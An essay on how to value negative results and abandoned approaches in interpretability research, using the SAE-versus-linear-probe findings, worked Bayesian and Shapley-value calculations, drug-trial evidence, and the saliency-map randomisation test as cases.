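# The counterfactual value of negative results and abandoned approaches in interpretability research

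## Negative results in interpretability and the methods they concern

In 2025, a Google DeepMind interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders, a method in which it had invested heavily, did worse than linear probes, a much simpler method. In an earlier progress update, the team had named scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing basic science on them as its two main goals. In the 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced that the team would give basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority.

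The counterfactual value of a negative result about sparse autoencoders depends on how long researchers would have kept working on them without it, and whether someone else would soon have published the same finding. It also depends on what the finding was, because people say "it did not work" about several different outcomes.

### Two ways to detect a harmful request

Suppose a company that runs a chatbot wants to detect requests for help with something harmful. It should flag "How do I pick my neighbour's lock while she is away?" but not "How do I pick a ripe melon?" A filter could use the words alone, but interpretability researchers look at what the model computes while it processes them.

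A language model breaks a request into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token, called activations, typically several thousand long. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the main list as something like a running total. Each component of the model takes in the current numbers and adds its own contribution. By the last token of the lock request, the total can carry information about the whole sentence.

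A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a labelled property. To detect harmful requests, for example, they label a few thousand requests as harmful or harmless, run the model on each one, and save the activations *h* at one chosen layer, often for the last token only. Then they fit one weight per activation, so that the score *w · h + b* is high for the harmful examples and low for the harmless ones. Checking a new request takes one multiplication per activation, a sum and a threshold, which requires very little compute. Because a probe needs labels, it can find only a property that someone has already thought of.

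A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts with no labels and no particular property in view. It is a second, smaller network, which researchers train on activations from a large body of text. Its first half, the encoder, turns the list *h* into a much longer list *z*. The SAEs that Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used for their main experiments had between about 16,000 and a million entries in that longer list. The second half, the decoder *D*, tries to rebuild *h* from *z*. In the standard form, training minimises

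‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity in *z*, which pushes most entries to zero, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Some newer versions instead impose a hard limit on the number of active entries. Each entry of *z* is a latent with its own fixed direction in activation space, so the SAE approximates the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

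Ideally each latent represents one concept. Most single neurons do not, and the usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading them over overlapping directions. The latents have no labels, so researchers look at the passages on which a latent is most active and guess what those passages have in common, or use a language model to do this.

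In a well-behaved SAE, the lock request might activate one latent for burglary, one for locks and one for how-to questions. The melon request would activate only the last of these. To turn latents into a detector, researchers compute each latent's average activity on the harmful and on the harmless training requests, keep the *k* latents whose averages differ most, and fit a classifier on those alone. Kantamneni and colleagues set *k* to 16 for a probe that a person could easily read, and to 128 for performance.

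A linear probe can use a model's activations directly, but Smith and colleagues expected a probe restricted to a few meaningful SAE latents to be less prone to learning accidental patterns in the training data. For example, if the harmful requests in the data happen to be longer than the harmless ones, a probe with thousands of free weights can learn to detect length and still appear to detect harm. They say they have since become less confident in this argument.

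### What counts as a fair test

An out-of-distribution (OOD) test, whose data differ in kind from the training data, can expose a probe that has learned length. New examples from the same collection would not, because the harmful requests are longer there too. Smith and colleagues built their OOD test partly from jailbreaks, text that users add to a request to get a model to comply when it would otherwise refuse. They trained their detectors with some jailbreaks and tested them with others. They also embedded harmful text in innocent requests, such as one to repeat the text in capital letters, so that a detector that had learned to spot alarming words would raise false alarms.

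Detecting harmful requests is a downstream task, meaning one that people can state without mentioning interpretability. Research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) needs such tasks because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses to check the results against. Kantamneni and colleagues observe that earlier work mostly graded SAEs on proxies such as reconstruction error instead. Researchers can easily optimise such a proxy, but a lower reconstruction error does not show whether an SAE will help detect harmful requests.

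A comparison also needs a baseline, a simpler method to measure the new one against, which here is the linear probe on raw activations. A weak baseline can make almost anything look useful. The probing team came to stress this in a companion post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, where they also wrote that a rigorous negative result is still an important contribution. The usual score is the AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

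### Four meanings of "it did not work"

Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* for publishing more negative results in machine learning. They define a negative result as an experiment's failure to reject the null hypothesis that a method does not predict significantly better than existing ones. This definition groups an SAE probe that clearly does worse than the linear probe with one that somebody tried on twenty requests and could not tell apart from it. A narrower definition is more useful for judging what a finding is worth. Under it, a negative result is a finding that a method does not do what researchers expected of it, or does it no better than a simpler method.

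**Outright failure** means that the method does not do the task at all. If the SAE probe's AUC stays near 0.5 on a large test set, then this SAE, at this layer of this model, does not support a detector of harmful requests built in this way. Another SAE still might, since poor settings or a coding error could produce the same score. Karl and colleagues reply to this objection that lucky settings and hand-picked datasets can also produce small improvements. This is a fair defence of publishing failures, but it does not help readers decide whether to believe a particular one. A failure is more believable if the same code succeeds on an easier property, such as the language of the request.

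The SAE probe catches most harmful requests, but fewer than the baseline, a linear probe. The company should then use the linear probe, whatever the reason for the gap. Even if the two performed equally well, the linear probe would be the better choice in practice because it avoids the cost of training an SAE.

In the comments on the DeepMind report, Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, and Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the report, disagreed about what a loss implies about SAEs themselves. Marks argued that even an SAE with a perfect dictionary might not yield probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs. When an obvious baseline from outside interpretability wins, he would conclude that the task needs interpretability less than people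 thought. He counts a linear probe as such a baseline if researchers use it only as a classifier and ignore the direction it finds. Nanda answered that people care about detecting harmful intent, so if linear probes can do it and SAEs cannot, that counts against SAEs.

Nanda's point is enough for choosing a tool. Marks's question matters more for choosing a research programme, because people respond to a verdict against SAEs by moving to other interpretability methods, but to a verdict against interpretability by leaving the field. Either verdict has two further limits. Smith and colleagues write that it is extremely hard to distinguish fundamental flaws from fixable ones, so a loss by current SAEs does not show how later ones will perform. Barez and colleagues regard open-ended discovery as the job researchers designed SAEs for, and probes as the more direct instrument once the concept is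 known. Poor results for SAEs at detecting known concepts are therefore weak evidence about how useful they are for discovery.

An inconclusive test provides too little information to show whether there is a difference, though it looks like a tie. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Statistics notes*, objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it shows no significant difference between treatments, since usually the trial has produced only an absence of evidence. A more recent paper on the same mistake, *Beyond “non-significant” results*, gives the two possible causes of such a result: there is no meaningful difference, or the data are too few or too variable to reveal one.

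It recommends equivalence testing as a remedy. Before seeing the data, researchers should choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. They then test whether the data rule out a difference larger than the margin in either direction, usually by checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. With a margin of 0.02 in AUC, three invented results would be interpreted as follows.

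| SAE probe minus linear probe | 90% interval | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| −0.050 | −0.070 to −0.030 | The linear probe is better by enough to matter |
| −0.001 | −0.008 to +0.006 | The two are equivalent for practical purposes |
| −0.001 | −0.091 to +0.089 | Nothing yet: either method could be much better |

The lower two rows have the same estimate, but only the equivalence finding is a negative result. The wide interval justifies running a larger test or deciding that the question is not worth one, but it gives no reason to drop SAEs.

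An abandoned approach is a line of research that a team or field has stopped pursuing, whether or not anyone showed that it fails. Some approaches are dropped without a test because funding ends, a student graduates, or the topic goes out of fashion. Karl and colleagues conjecture that many interesting ideas are never pursued or published because the field rewards improved scores. Abandoning an untested approach is evidence about people's priorities and at most weak evidence about the method.

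A real negative result can lead researchers to abandon related approaches that it didn't test. Barez and colleagues recall that Minsky and Papert (1969) studied which functions particular neural architectures could and could not represent, and that their results contributed to a temporary decline of neural-network research. The decline extended well beyond the architectures they had studied. Any estimate of a negative result's value has to subtract the harm from wrongly dropped approaches, which are those that researchers give up after the result but that would have worked.

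### Counterfactual value

The counterfactual value of a finding is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if nobody had made or shared it. Suppose five teams are each about to spend three months on an SAE detector for harmful requests, and a report persuades all of them to use a linear probe instead. The report saves them a total of fifteen months of work. If another group would have published the same result one month later, the teams would have stopped then anyway, so the report saves them only five months.

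Karl and colleagues come close to this idea without using the term. They argue that once a failure is public, other researchers need not repeat it, and those who still believe in the approach have a much better starting point. The organisers of the Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP, an annual meeting on language processing, complain in their 2026 call for papers that researchers have no opportunity to learn what others have already tried. *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026), which concerns AI agents that run experiments, describes a recorded failure as a reusable constraint that narrows the next proposal. That description is more exact than "warning", and it fits human researchers too. A report that specifies which version of a method failed, and on what, rules out only some experiments.

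The counterfactual value of a negative result is different from the quality of the paper that reports it. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) proposes to judge negative results by the importance of the question, the rigour of the experiments, whether the conclusion is reproducible, whether the researchers examined other explanations, and whether the findings change the community's understanding or its future decisions. Only the last criterion is about counterfactual value, though the others affect it, since a careless result may be wrong and people may rightly ignore it. Even a faultless study changes no decisions if nobody intended to use the method it tests. Informal notes, on the other hand, can change many decisions. Smith and colleagues published their findings as a set of "snippets" because they did not consider them a good fit for a paper.

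The attention a negative result receives is also a poor guide to its counterfactual value. The DeepMind report received plenty of attention, and moderators of the forum where it appeared promoted it to their curated selection. A finding has to reach people to change what they do, but readers who had already given up on SAEs had no reason to change their plans. A private message to one colleague just before an expensive training run could be worth more than a post that thousands of people read and agree with.

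The DeepMind report should be compared with a world that still has the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues, which Smith and colleagues cite in the report as parallel work on much the same question. Smith and colleagues also called their probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own", and Nanda listed several other reasons for his change of mind, including failed attempts on other tasks and known defects of SAEs. So the team might well have turned away from SAEs anyway, perhaps some months later. Nobody can observe that alternative, so any estimate of the report's value depends on a guess about the length of the delay.

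## How to calculate what a negative result is worth

Besides the delay, an estimate depends on guesses about how likely the approach was to work, how strongly a failed test counts against it, how many people leave because of the failure, and what they gain or lose by leaving. Putting a number on each shows which guesses matter. The example below uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple, and they are not estimates of anything in interpretability research.

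### Updating on a failed test

Suppose 100 researchers are working on one approach, such as building detectors of harmful requests from sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents. Their prior probability that the approach is useful is 0.5. A team then tests the approach and reports a failure.

How far the failure should lower that 0.5 depends on how often useful and useless approaches fail such tests. A useful approach can fail because of poor settings, a coding error or an unsuitable task, say 40% of the time. A useless one fails more often, say 90% of the time, and otherwise passes by luck or because the baseline was weak. Out of 200 approaches, half of them useful, 40 useful ones and 90 useless ones would fail. The probability that an approach is useful after one failure is therefore 40/130, or about 0.31.

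Each further failure multiplies the odds that the approach is useful by 0.4/0.9, or 4/9. Starting from even odds, the probability falls to about 0.16 after two failures, 0.08 after three and 0.04 after four.

Only the ratio between the two failure rates matters. If useful approaches also failed this test 90% of the time, a failure would leave the probability at 0.5, just as an inconclusive test would. A failure counts for more when the test's code has already succeeded on an easier property, because useful approaches might then fail only 20% of the time. One failure would then lower the probability to 0.18, nearly as low as two failures of the cruder test would.

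The figures for several failures assume that the tests are independent, meaning that for an approach of given usefulness, the result of one test doesn't affect the odds of the next. Real tests are less independent, because teams often use the same open models, published SAEs and datasets, and borrow each other's training recipes. A flaw that spoiled one test may well spoil another. Suppose that after a first failure, a useful approach fails the second test 70% of the time instead of 40%, and a useless one 95% of the time instead of 90%. The probability that the approach is useful is then 0.25 after two failures, not 0.16. If the second test repeats the first exactly, the probability stays at 0.31. Researchers also choose which results to publish, so the failures a reader sees are not a random sample of the tests people ran.

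### Valuing the decision

Lowering the probability that an approach is useful has no value until somebody acts on it. Suppose that 20 of the 100 researchers move to other work half a year earlier than they otherwise would have, which redirects 10 researcher-years. If the approach is useless, each redirected year gains 0.6 units, where a unit is any agreed measure of useful research, for a total gain of 6. If the approach is useful, each redirected year loses 2 units, for a total loss of 20. The loss per year is larger because we assume that a year spent on something that works is worth much more than a year spent on a typical alternative.

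Writing *p* for the probability that the approach is useful, *N* for the number who move and *T* for the years by which they move earlier,

expected gain = *N* × *T* × [0.6 × (1 − *p*) − 2 × *p*]

With *N* = 20 and *T* = 0.5 this comes to 6 − 26*p*, which is positive when *p* is below 6/26, or about 0.23.

| Failures so far | Probability that the approach is useful | Expected gain if 20 researchers move |
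|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −7.0 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −2.0 |
| 2 | 0.16 | +1.7 |
| 3 | 0.08 | +3.9 |
| 4 | 0.04 | +5.0 |

So the researchers should stay after one failure and move after two. If the two tests share flaws, as in the variant that leaves 0.25, they should stay even after the second failure.

*N* and *T* multiply the gain and the loss alike, so they change the size of both but not the break-even point. If the evidence brings the move forward by only a month, *T* is one-twelfth of a year, and the most the 20 researchers could gain falls from 6 units to 1.

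A negative result's value also depends on the reader's starting belief. Researchers who began at 0.8 would need four failures before moving on was worthwhile, while those who began at 0.3 would need only one. The same report can therefore be worth several units to one group of readers and nothing to another.

I am least sure of the loss of 20, which is right only if a useful approach loses just half a year of work from these 20 people. If their departure also discourages newcomers, the loss might be 40. The break-even point would then fall to 0.13, and moving would be worthwhile only after a third failure.

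The value of a failure is easy to misjudge because it is bad news for people who hoped the approach would work. Tomasik (2007), in *Expected value of information*, warns that the colloquial definition of the value of information, the change in expected value before and after learning something, can mislead. Researchers whose probability that the approach works has dropped from 0.5 to 0.16 expect less from their current work than they did before, but the tests did not make that work worse. The value of the negative results is the expected value of the best action now minus that of the action the researchers would have taken without the tests, both calculated with the new probability. After two failures, this difference is the 1.7 units in the table.

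We can use the same comparison to value tests before anyone runs them. A single test is worth nothing here, because the researchers would stay whether it passed or failed. A pair of tests is worth about 0.83 units, because in the 48.5% of cases where both fail, the researchers move and gain 1.7 units. In all other cases they stay. A funder who assessed the two tests separately would therefore reject both.

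### Dividing the credit between several failures

Suppose four teams publish failures on the same day. The probability falls to 0.04, the 20 researchers move, and the expected gain is about 5 units. If one of the four reports had not existed, the other three would have lowered the probability to 0.08, and the same 20 people would have moved on the same day. Each report therefore has a counterfactual value of zero, although the four together are worth about 5 units. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) collects other examples in which counterfactual value seems to give the wrong answer when several people contribute.

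With only two reports, the error is in the opposite direction. Neither is enough alone, so removing either one loses the whole 1.7 units, and each team can correctly claim 1.7. Their claims add up to 3.4, twice what the field gained. EA Forum's *Shapley values*, a reference page on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, attributes this double counting to people failing to consider what would happen if others did not cooperate.

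The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is one way to divide credit so that the shares add up to the total and contributors who did the same thing get the same credit. EA Forum describes it loosely as a contributor's average counterfactual impact over all the ways the group could have come together. The four reports could arrive one at a time in 24 possible orders. In each order, the first report changes nobody's decision, the second takes the probability below 0.23 and gets credit for the full 5.02 units, and the last two add nothing. Each report comes second in 6 of the 24 orders, so its Shapley value is 5.02 × 6/24, or about 1.26.

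These imagined orders serve only to divide credit, but the real publication dates affect the counterfactual value. If the reports had appeared three months apart, removing either of the first two would have delayed the move by three months. That is half of the six months gained, so each would have a counterfactual value of about 2.5 units. The last two would still have none. Real cases, including the overlapping SAE findings of 2024 and 2025, fall between simultaneous and well-spaced publication.

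Shapley values depend on who counts as a contributor, which the method does not determine. Suppose all four teams relied on code from a fifth group, without which none of them could have run a test. If that group is included, it receives 60% of the total, about 3 units, and each report's share drops from 1.26 to 0.5, even though the research is the same. *Shapley values an introductory example* states that there is no mathematically "correct" way to assign credit, only methods with sensible properties.

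Shapley values are the wrong measure for choosing the next experiment. Under the same rule, a fifth failed test would receive about 1.1 units of credit, even though the researchers have already moved and it would change nothing. A team planning a test needs to compare what will happen with it and without it, given what others are likely to do, so the ordinary counterfactual is the right measure. Shapley values are better suited to judging a track record afterwards, when scoring all four teams at zero would discourage the work that together led researchers to move.

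### How information can do harm

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an ideal decision-maker always prefers to collect free evidence before deciding rather than ignore it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies two forerunners of the argument, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

The proof is short. Let *U*(*a* | *e*) be the expected value of an action *a* after a test result *e*. Someone who looks at the result can choose the best action for each *e*, while someone who ignores it must choose one action for all of them. Averaged over the possible results,

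Σ *P*(*e*) max *U*(*a* | *e*) ≥ max Σ *P*(*e*) *U*(*a* | *e*)

where each maximum is over the available actions. The left side cannot be smaller, because the person who looks can always act as if they had not. The two sides are equal when no result would change the decision, as with the single test in the example.

The guarantee holds only in expectation. A useful approach still fails two independent tests 16% of the time, and researchers who then leave it lose 20 units even though they reasoned correctly. The guarantee also assumes that the evidence is free, that the decision-maker updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected value, and that making the observation does not itself change how well the actions turn out. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that the theorem does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs, under the plausible theories of how such people should decide. This exception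 is relevant here because few researchers could say whether their prior for an approach is 0.3 or 0.6.

A larger problem is that research communities don't make ideal decisions. Suppose the 20 researchers overreact and leave after a single failure, when the probability is still 0.31. Leaving at that point loses an expected 2 units. The test fails in 65% of cases, so before anyone runs it, publishing the result has an expected value of −1.3 units compared with not publishing it.

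A community can also settle on the worse method without anyone misreading the evidence. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, Zollman (2007) simulated scientists who each work on whichever method currently looks better, judging by their own results and those they receive from colleagues. In some contexts the community was more reliable when its members knew less about each other's results. If results spread to everyone at once, an early run of bad luck can make the better method look worse to the whole community. Everyone then drops it, so no new evidence can correct the mistake. When results spread slowly, scientists who haven't yet seen the bad results keep testing the method. But the community also takes longer to reach a conclusion, and Zollman found this trade-off between reliability and speed to be robust.

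*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) begins with the history of research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study of stomach biopsies found no bacteria, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The study used a stain that showed the responsible organism poorly, and researchers did not seriously return to the idea until the 1980s. In the terms of the worked example, readers assumed that a negative result was unlikely if the hypothesis was correct, but with that stain it was likely.

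The paper's model has two ways to keep scientists on different approaches for long enough: limiting the information they receive, or giving them extreme beliefs that a few bad results cannot shift. Either can help, but when the two are combined, the scientists never converge on the better approach.

*In Epistemic Networks Is Less Really More?* (2017) reports that the benefit of less communication in these simulations is not robust to changes in the model's parameters. *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* questions whether temporary diversity of approaches is decisive for efficient research at all. By contrast, *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many known ways to improve group decisions, including noise in communication and people's reluctance to change what they are doing,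 work by increasing such diversity.

I think this is a weak case for withholding negative results but a reasonable one for not having everyone act on them at once. Nobody can check whether interpretability research falls in the region of the model where less communication helps. But it is clear enough that the harm arises only if everyone leaves. In the worked example, 80 of the 100 researchers stay and can still discover that the first failures were misleading.

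### Evidence from drug development

Drug development provides better evidence on how people respond to failures, because companies must disclose many of their trials and a lot of money is involved. Two studies are relevant to the calculation, one on what happens when failures stay secret and one on what happens when they become public.

*The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) models two firms that compete to develop a valuable but uncertain drug and can switch to a safer, less valuable project. Successes are public, for instance through patents, but a firm that reaches a dead end switches without disclosing it, because it benefits if its rival keeps working on the dead end. Akcigit and Liu chose parameters from pharmaceutical industry reports, including a prior of about 17% that the risky project is good, and compared the result with the outcome when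 the firms share everything.

| | Firms hide dead ends | Firms share everything |
|---|---|---|
| Firm-years of risky research per successful drug | 14.9 | 11 |
| Research cost per successful drug | $499 million | $382 million |
| Average wasted risky research, slower firm | 9.6 months | 0 |
| Average wasted risky research, faster firm | 11.4 months | 0 |

These figures come from a calibrated model, not from measurements of real firms. The total loss in the model is 12–13% of the value that full sharing would produce, and almost all of it comes from firms repeating work that their rival already knows to be fruitless. Even a small incentive to hide results is enough to cause this loss, which is still 12% when the net return from the safe project is one dollar.

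Secrecy can lead the slower firm to drop a research line that would have worked, as well as to duplicate work. The firm grows more pessimistic the longer it hears nothing from its rival, because the rival may have found a dead end and kept quiet. By Akcigit and Liu's formula, the firm's estimate of the probability that the risky line is good falls from about 17% to about 6% over 36 months of silence, and then the firm gives up. These early exits account for little of the loss in the model, but Akcigit and Liu caution that the figure leaves out consumers, who may wait years longer for a drug.

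They propose that a mediator collect money from both firms and pay a fee to whichever first proves that the line of research is fruitless. When the safe project returns a net $10 million, fees of about $4.7 million for the slower firm and $1.8 million for the faster one would recover losses of $22 million. Interpretability researchers rarely compete for a single prize of this kind, so they have less reason to hide failures. But a failure that nobody found time to write up still leads others to repeat the work.

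Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, measured what firms do when a competitor's failure becomes public. The data cover 10,639 projects, each one drug for one disease, that entered phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first major test of whether a drug works. Krieger compared projects in the two quarters after a competitor's failure with projects of the same age and disease area that had received no such news.

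The response depended on how closely the failed project resembled the firm's own. The rate at which firms ended their own projects rose by 109% when the competitor's drug used the same biological mechanism against the same disease, and by 17% when it used the same mechanism against a different disease. The rate did not change significantly, on average, when the competitor's drug treated the same disease by a different mechanism. In a case that fits this pattern, Incyte announced in 2018 that its cancer drug epacadostat had failed, after which NewLink Genetics stopped a melanoma trial of a drug with the same mechanism and Bristol-Myers closed three trials of its own.

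Similar drugs might fail at about the same time for their own reasons, without any firm learning from another. Krieger addressed this by looking only at younger projects, whose own trials were unlikely to have finished, and found effects of similar size. Exit rates also did not change significantly before the competitor's announcement.

Firms gave less weight to news of a failure when they had better evidence of their own or expected more soon. Projects already in phase III trials showed no significant response to phase II failures. After the same mechanism failed in a different disease, exits rose by about 85% among projects with few remaining competitors that shared the mechanism, but by only 7–16%, depending on the controls, among projects with many. Owners of projects in the second group could expect further results from those competitors.

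Most projects continued even when their chance of ending doubled. The average project had a 1.2% chance of ending in any quarter, so about two of 100 would stop within half a year without a failure elsewhere, and about five would stop after the most relevant kind of failure. If 20 of 100 researchers moved, that would be a strong response. It is not absurd, since a researcher can change topic far more easily than a firm can abandon a trial, but a real estimate should start from evidence about who moved rather than from how convincing the result was.

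Krieger also estimated that, without learning from competitors' failures, firms would have terminated 129 fewer projects in total, about 5%, and carried out 1,683 more quarters of active phase II research, which implies that they redirected more than $2 billion. The estimate holds the number of projects fixed, although firms would probably start different ones if failures stayed secret. It also cannot show whether redirecting that money was a gain or a loss, because nobody knows how many of the abandoned drugs would have worked.

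### Five questions for each case

Nobody can fill in the formula precisely for a real negative result, but it shows what to look for. One of the questions below covers something the formula leaves out.

1. What exactly was ruled out? A probability of 0.04 for one kind of SAE detector is not a probability of 0.04 for every use of SAEs. Drug firms made this distinction when they reacted much less to a failure in a different disease. A verdict that people apply too broadly turns a gain into a loss.

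2. Who changed course? This is *N*, and it needs evidence such as a team's announcement of new priorities or a change in what people build.

3. How soon would others have found it? This sets *T*. Parallel work on the same question suggests months, or even weeks. A finding that required unusual access, or a test nobody else had thought to run, could have been years away.

4. Did the verdict hold? Later work decides whether the redirected years belong with the 6 units gained or the 20 lost. A verdict that nobody has challenged may simply be one that nobody has tested again, since the people who could have overturned it are working on something else.

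5. What else did the work leave behind? A team that sets out to show that a method works, and fails, may still produce a dataset, a stronger baseline or a test that others use on the next method. None of this appears in the formula, which counts only the people who moved. It can have value even when *N* is zero.

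## Saliency maps and the randomisation test

The earliest case is from 2018 and involves image classifiers. A classifier might label a photograph "junco", a kind of small bird. A saliency map is an image of the same size that highlights the pixels that mattered for this label. If the highlighted pixels lie on the bird, the classifier appears to have used the right evidence, but if they lie on the branch, it may have learned to recognise branches instead.

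The simplest saliency map shows the gradient, which is how much a slight change to each pixel would change the score for "junco". Computing it takes one backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses. Raw gradient maps tend to be noisy, so researchers developed methods that gave cleaner pictures. One, Guided Backprop, sets negative values to zero at each layer during the backward pass, and its maps often look like line drawings of the object.

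People use these maps because they do not know which pixels a network relies on, so they had no correct maps to check them against. Researchers therefore judged the methods largely by eye. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, observe that Guided Backprop's maps look more appealing than plain gradients but are not better in any clear sense. A person recognises a junco by its outline, so a map of the outline seems convincing even if the network uses something else.

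### Destroying what the network has learned

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test that does not require a correct map for comparison. If a map shows what a network has learned, it should change when researchers destroy that learning.

They did this by replacing the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with random ones. They started at the output layer and worked towards the input, drawing a new map at each step. In a variant, they randomised a single layer and left the others as trained. They also trained a new network on data with shuffled labels, which it could fit only by memorising them. It did so for more than 95% of the training images, but did no better than guessing on new ones.

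The weight test covered Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The label test used only the smaller networks. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps on four measures: the rank correlation of signed pixel values, the rank correlation of absolute pixel values, a structural similarity index (SSIM) that compares images patch by patch, and the correlation of edge directions.

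| Method | How it makes the map | Result when the weights are random |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a small change in each pixel | Map changes (pass) |
| Grad-CAM | Activations of the last convolutional layer, weighted by gradients | Map changes (pass) |
| Gradient × input | Gradient times the pixel's value | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients averaged between a blank image and the real one, times the difference between the two | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
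| Guided Backprop | Gradient without the negative values | Almost no change (fail) |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM times Guided Backprop | Almost no change (fail) |

Another network in the study estimated children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Its Guided Backprop map was almost identical to the map for a version whose weights were all random. A doctor could not have told from the second map that the network could not estimate age.

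Multiplying the gradient by the input explains the mixed results in the middle of the table. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the background pixels are zero, so their product with any gradient is also zero, and the digit's shape appears in the map whatever the weights are. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) also found that multiplying by the input carries the input's patterns into the map. They add that the conclusions about images do not transfer directly to text.

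The Guided Backprop maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no trained network. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that methods that fail the test cannot help with tasks that depend on what a particular network has learned, such as debugging. They described their paper as a stepping stone to more rigorous evaluation, "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

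### Objections to the test

Sundararajan and Taly, who helped develop integrated gradients, replied in the same year that their method passes the test if the comparison keeps the signs. The figures in the original paper support this, since the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The remaining disagreement is about how people use the maps. Anyone who drops the signs to get a simple heat map gets one that depends much less on the network.

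Yona and Greenfeld blame the choice of tasks. A picture of a digit contains only the digit, so even a random network may respond mainly to it, and the maps before and after randomisation could be similar and both be right. They therefore built tasks in which a trained network should ignore part of the image. In one, each image combined two photographs, one from each of two groups of objects, and only the object from the first group determined the label, so an espresso next to a baboon was labelled "espresso". Guided Backprop highlighted both halves of the image when the network had random weights, but only the espresso after training.

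This shows that Guided Backprop maps can depend on what a network has learned, but not that they do so on the ordinary photographs people use them for. The evidence is mostly example maps compared by eye. Yona and Greenfeld also accept the idea behind the test, that nobody should explain a model with a method that is independent of it.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the scoring. For two maps *A* and *B*, SSIM includes the factor

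(2σ_AB + *C*) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + *C*)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and *C* is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so the plain gradient may owe part of its good score to being noisy.

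They also point out that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, random layers above them cannot make the lake affect the output. Some networks have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of one such network, its outputs stayed strongly correlated with the originals, so an accurate map should have stayed similar too.

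To check the ranking, they also blurred the patches that each method marked as most important and measured how far the network's score fell. On average across 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Guided Backprop did substantially better than the gradient and integrated gradients, both of which had ranked above it in the randomisation test. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Binder and several of his co-authors had helped develop, also did substantially better than those two. Binder and his co-authors concede that blurring is an imperfect test as well, because it creates images unlike any the network was trained on. They advise using randomisation only as a yes-or-no check, and not to rank the methods that pass.

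So the test can fail a good method or pass a poor one. The X-ray example is still hard to excuse, because all of that network's weights were random, so no trained lower layers remained to keep the map stable. Even if the map correctly showed where a random network responds, a doctor could not have used it to tell a working network from a useless one.

### What changed in practice

Some researchers did choose their methods differently because of the 2018 result. *Deep Learning-Based Long Term Mortality Prediction in the National Lung Screening Trial* used saliency maps to interpret predictions from chest scans, and it cites that result as the reason for using gradients and Grad-CAM instead of Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM.

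The best available count suggests that few researchers adopted the test itself in its first two years. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 361 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced, applied or evaluated a method for explaining models. It lists five that used the weight test, three of which also used the label test. The number is low partly because the survey includes papers from before 2018 and explanations other than saliency maps. But of the 312 papers that introduced a new method, 33% supported it only with examples that looked convincing. This share fell over the period, though it is unclear from the survey whether the 2018 paper contributed.

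In medical imaging, Grad-CAM is now the usual choice. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* found that 47 of 127 studies used some explanation method, and 31 of those used Grad-CAM. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, Grad-CAM accounts for 36 of 76 recorded uses of explanation methods. Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test in 2018, but these counts don't show whether researchers chose it for that reason. They may have chosen it because it was familiar. Careful checks of the maps remain uncommon in some areas. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* criticises several papers on diagnosing glaucoma for presenting heat maps without evaluating them systematically.

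Researchers have since applied the test beyond its original setting. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied it to networks that locate objects in images, and *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (2024) to estimates of how uncertain an explanation is. The results do not always match those from 2018. In *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that analyse electrocardiograms, most methods' maps lost all correlation with the originals after full randomisation. Guided Backprop's maps kept some correlation, as expected, but so did the plain gradient's, although that method had passed the test on images.

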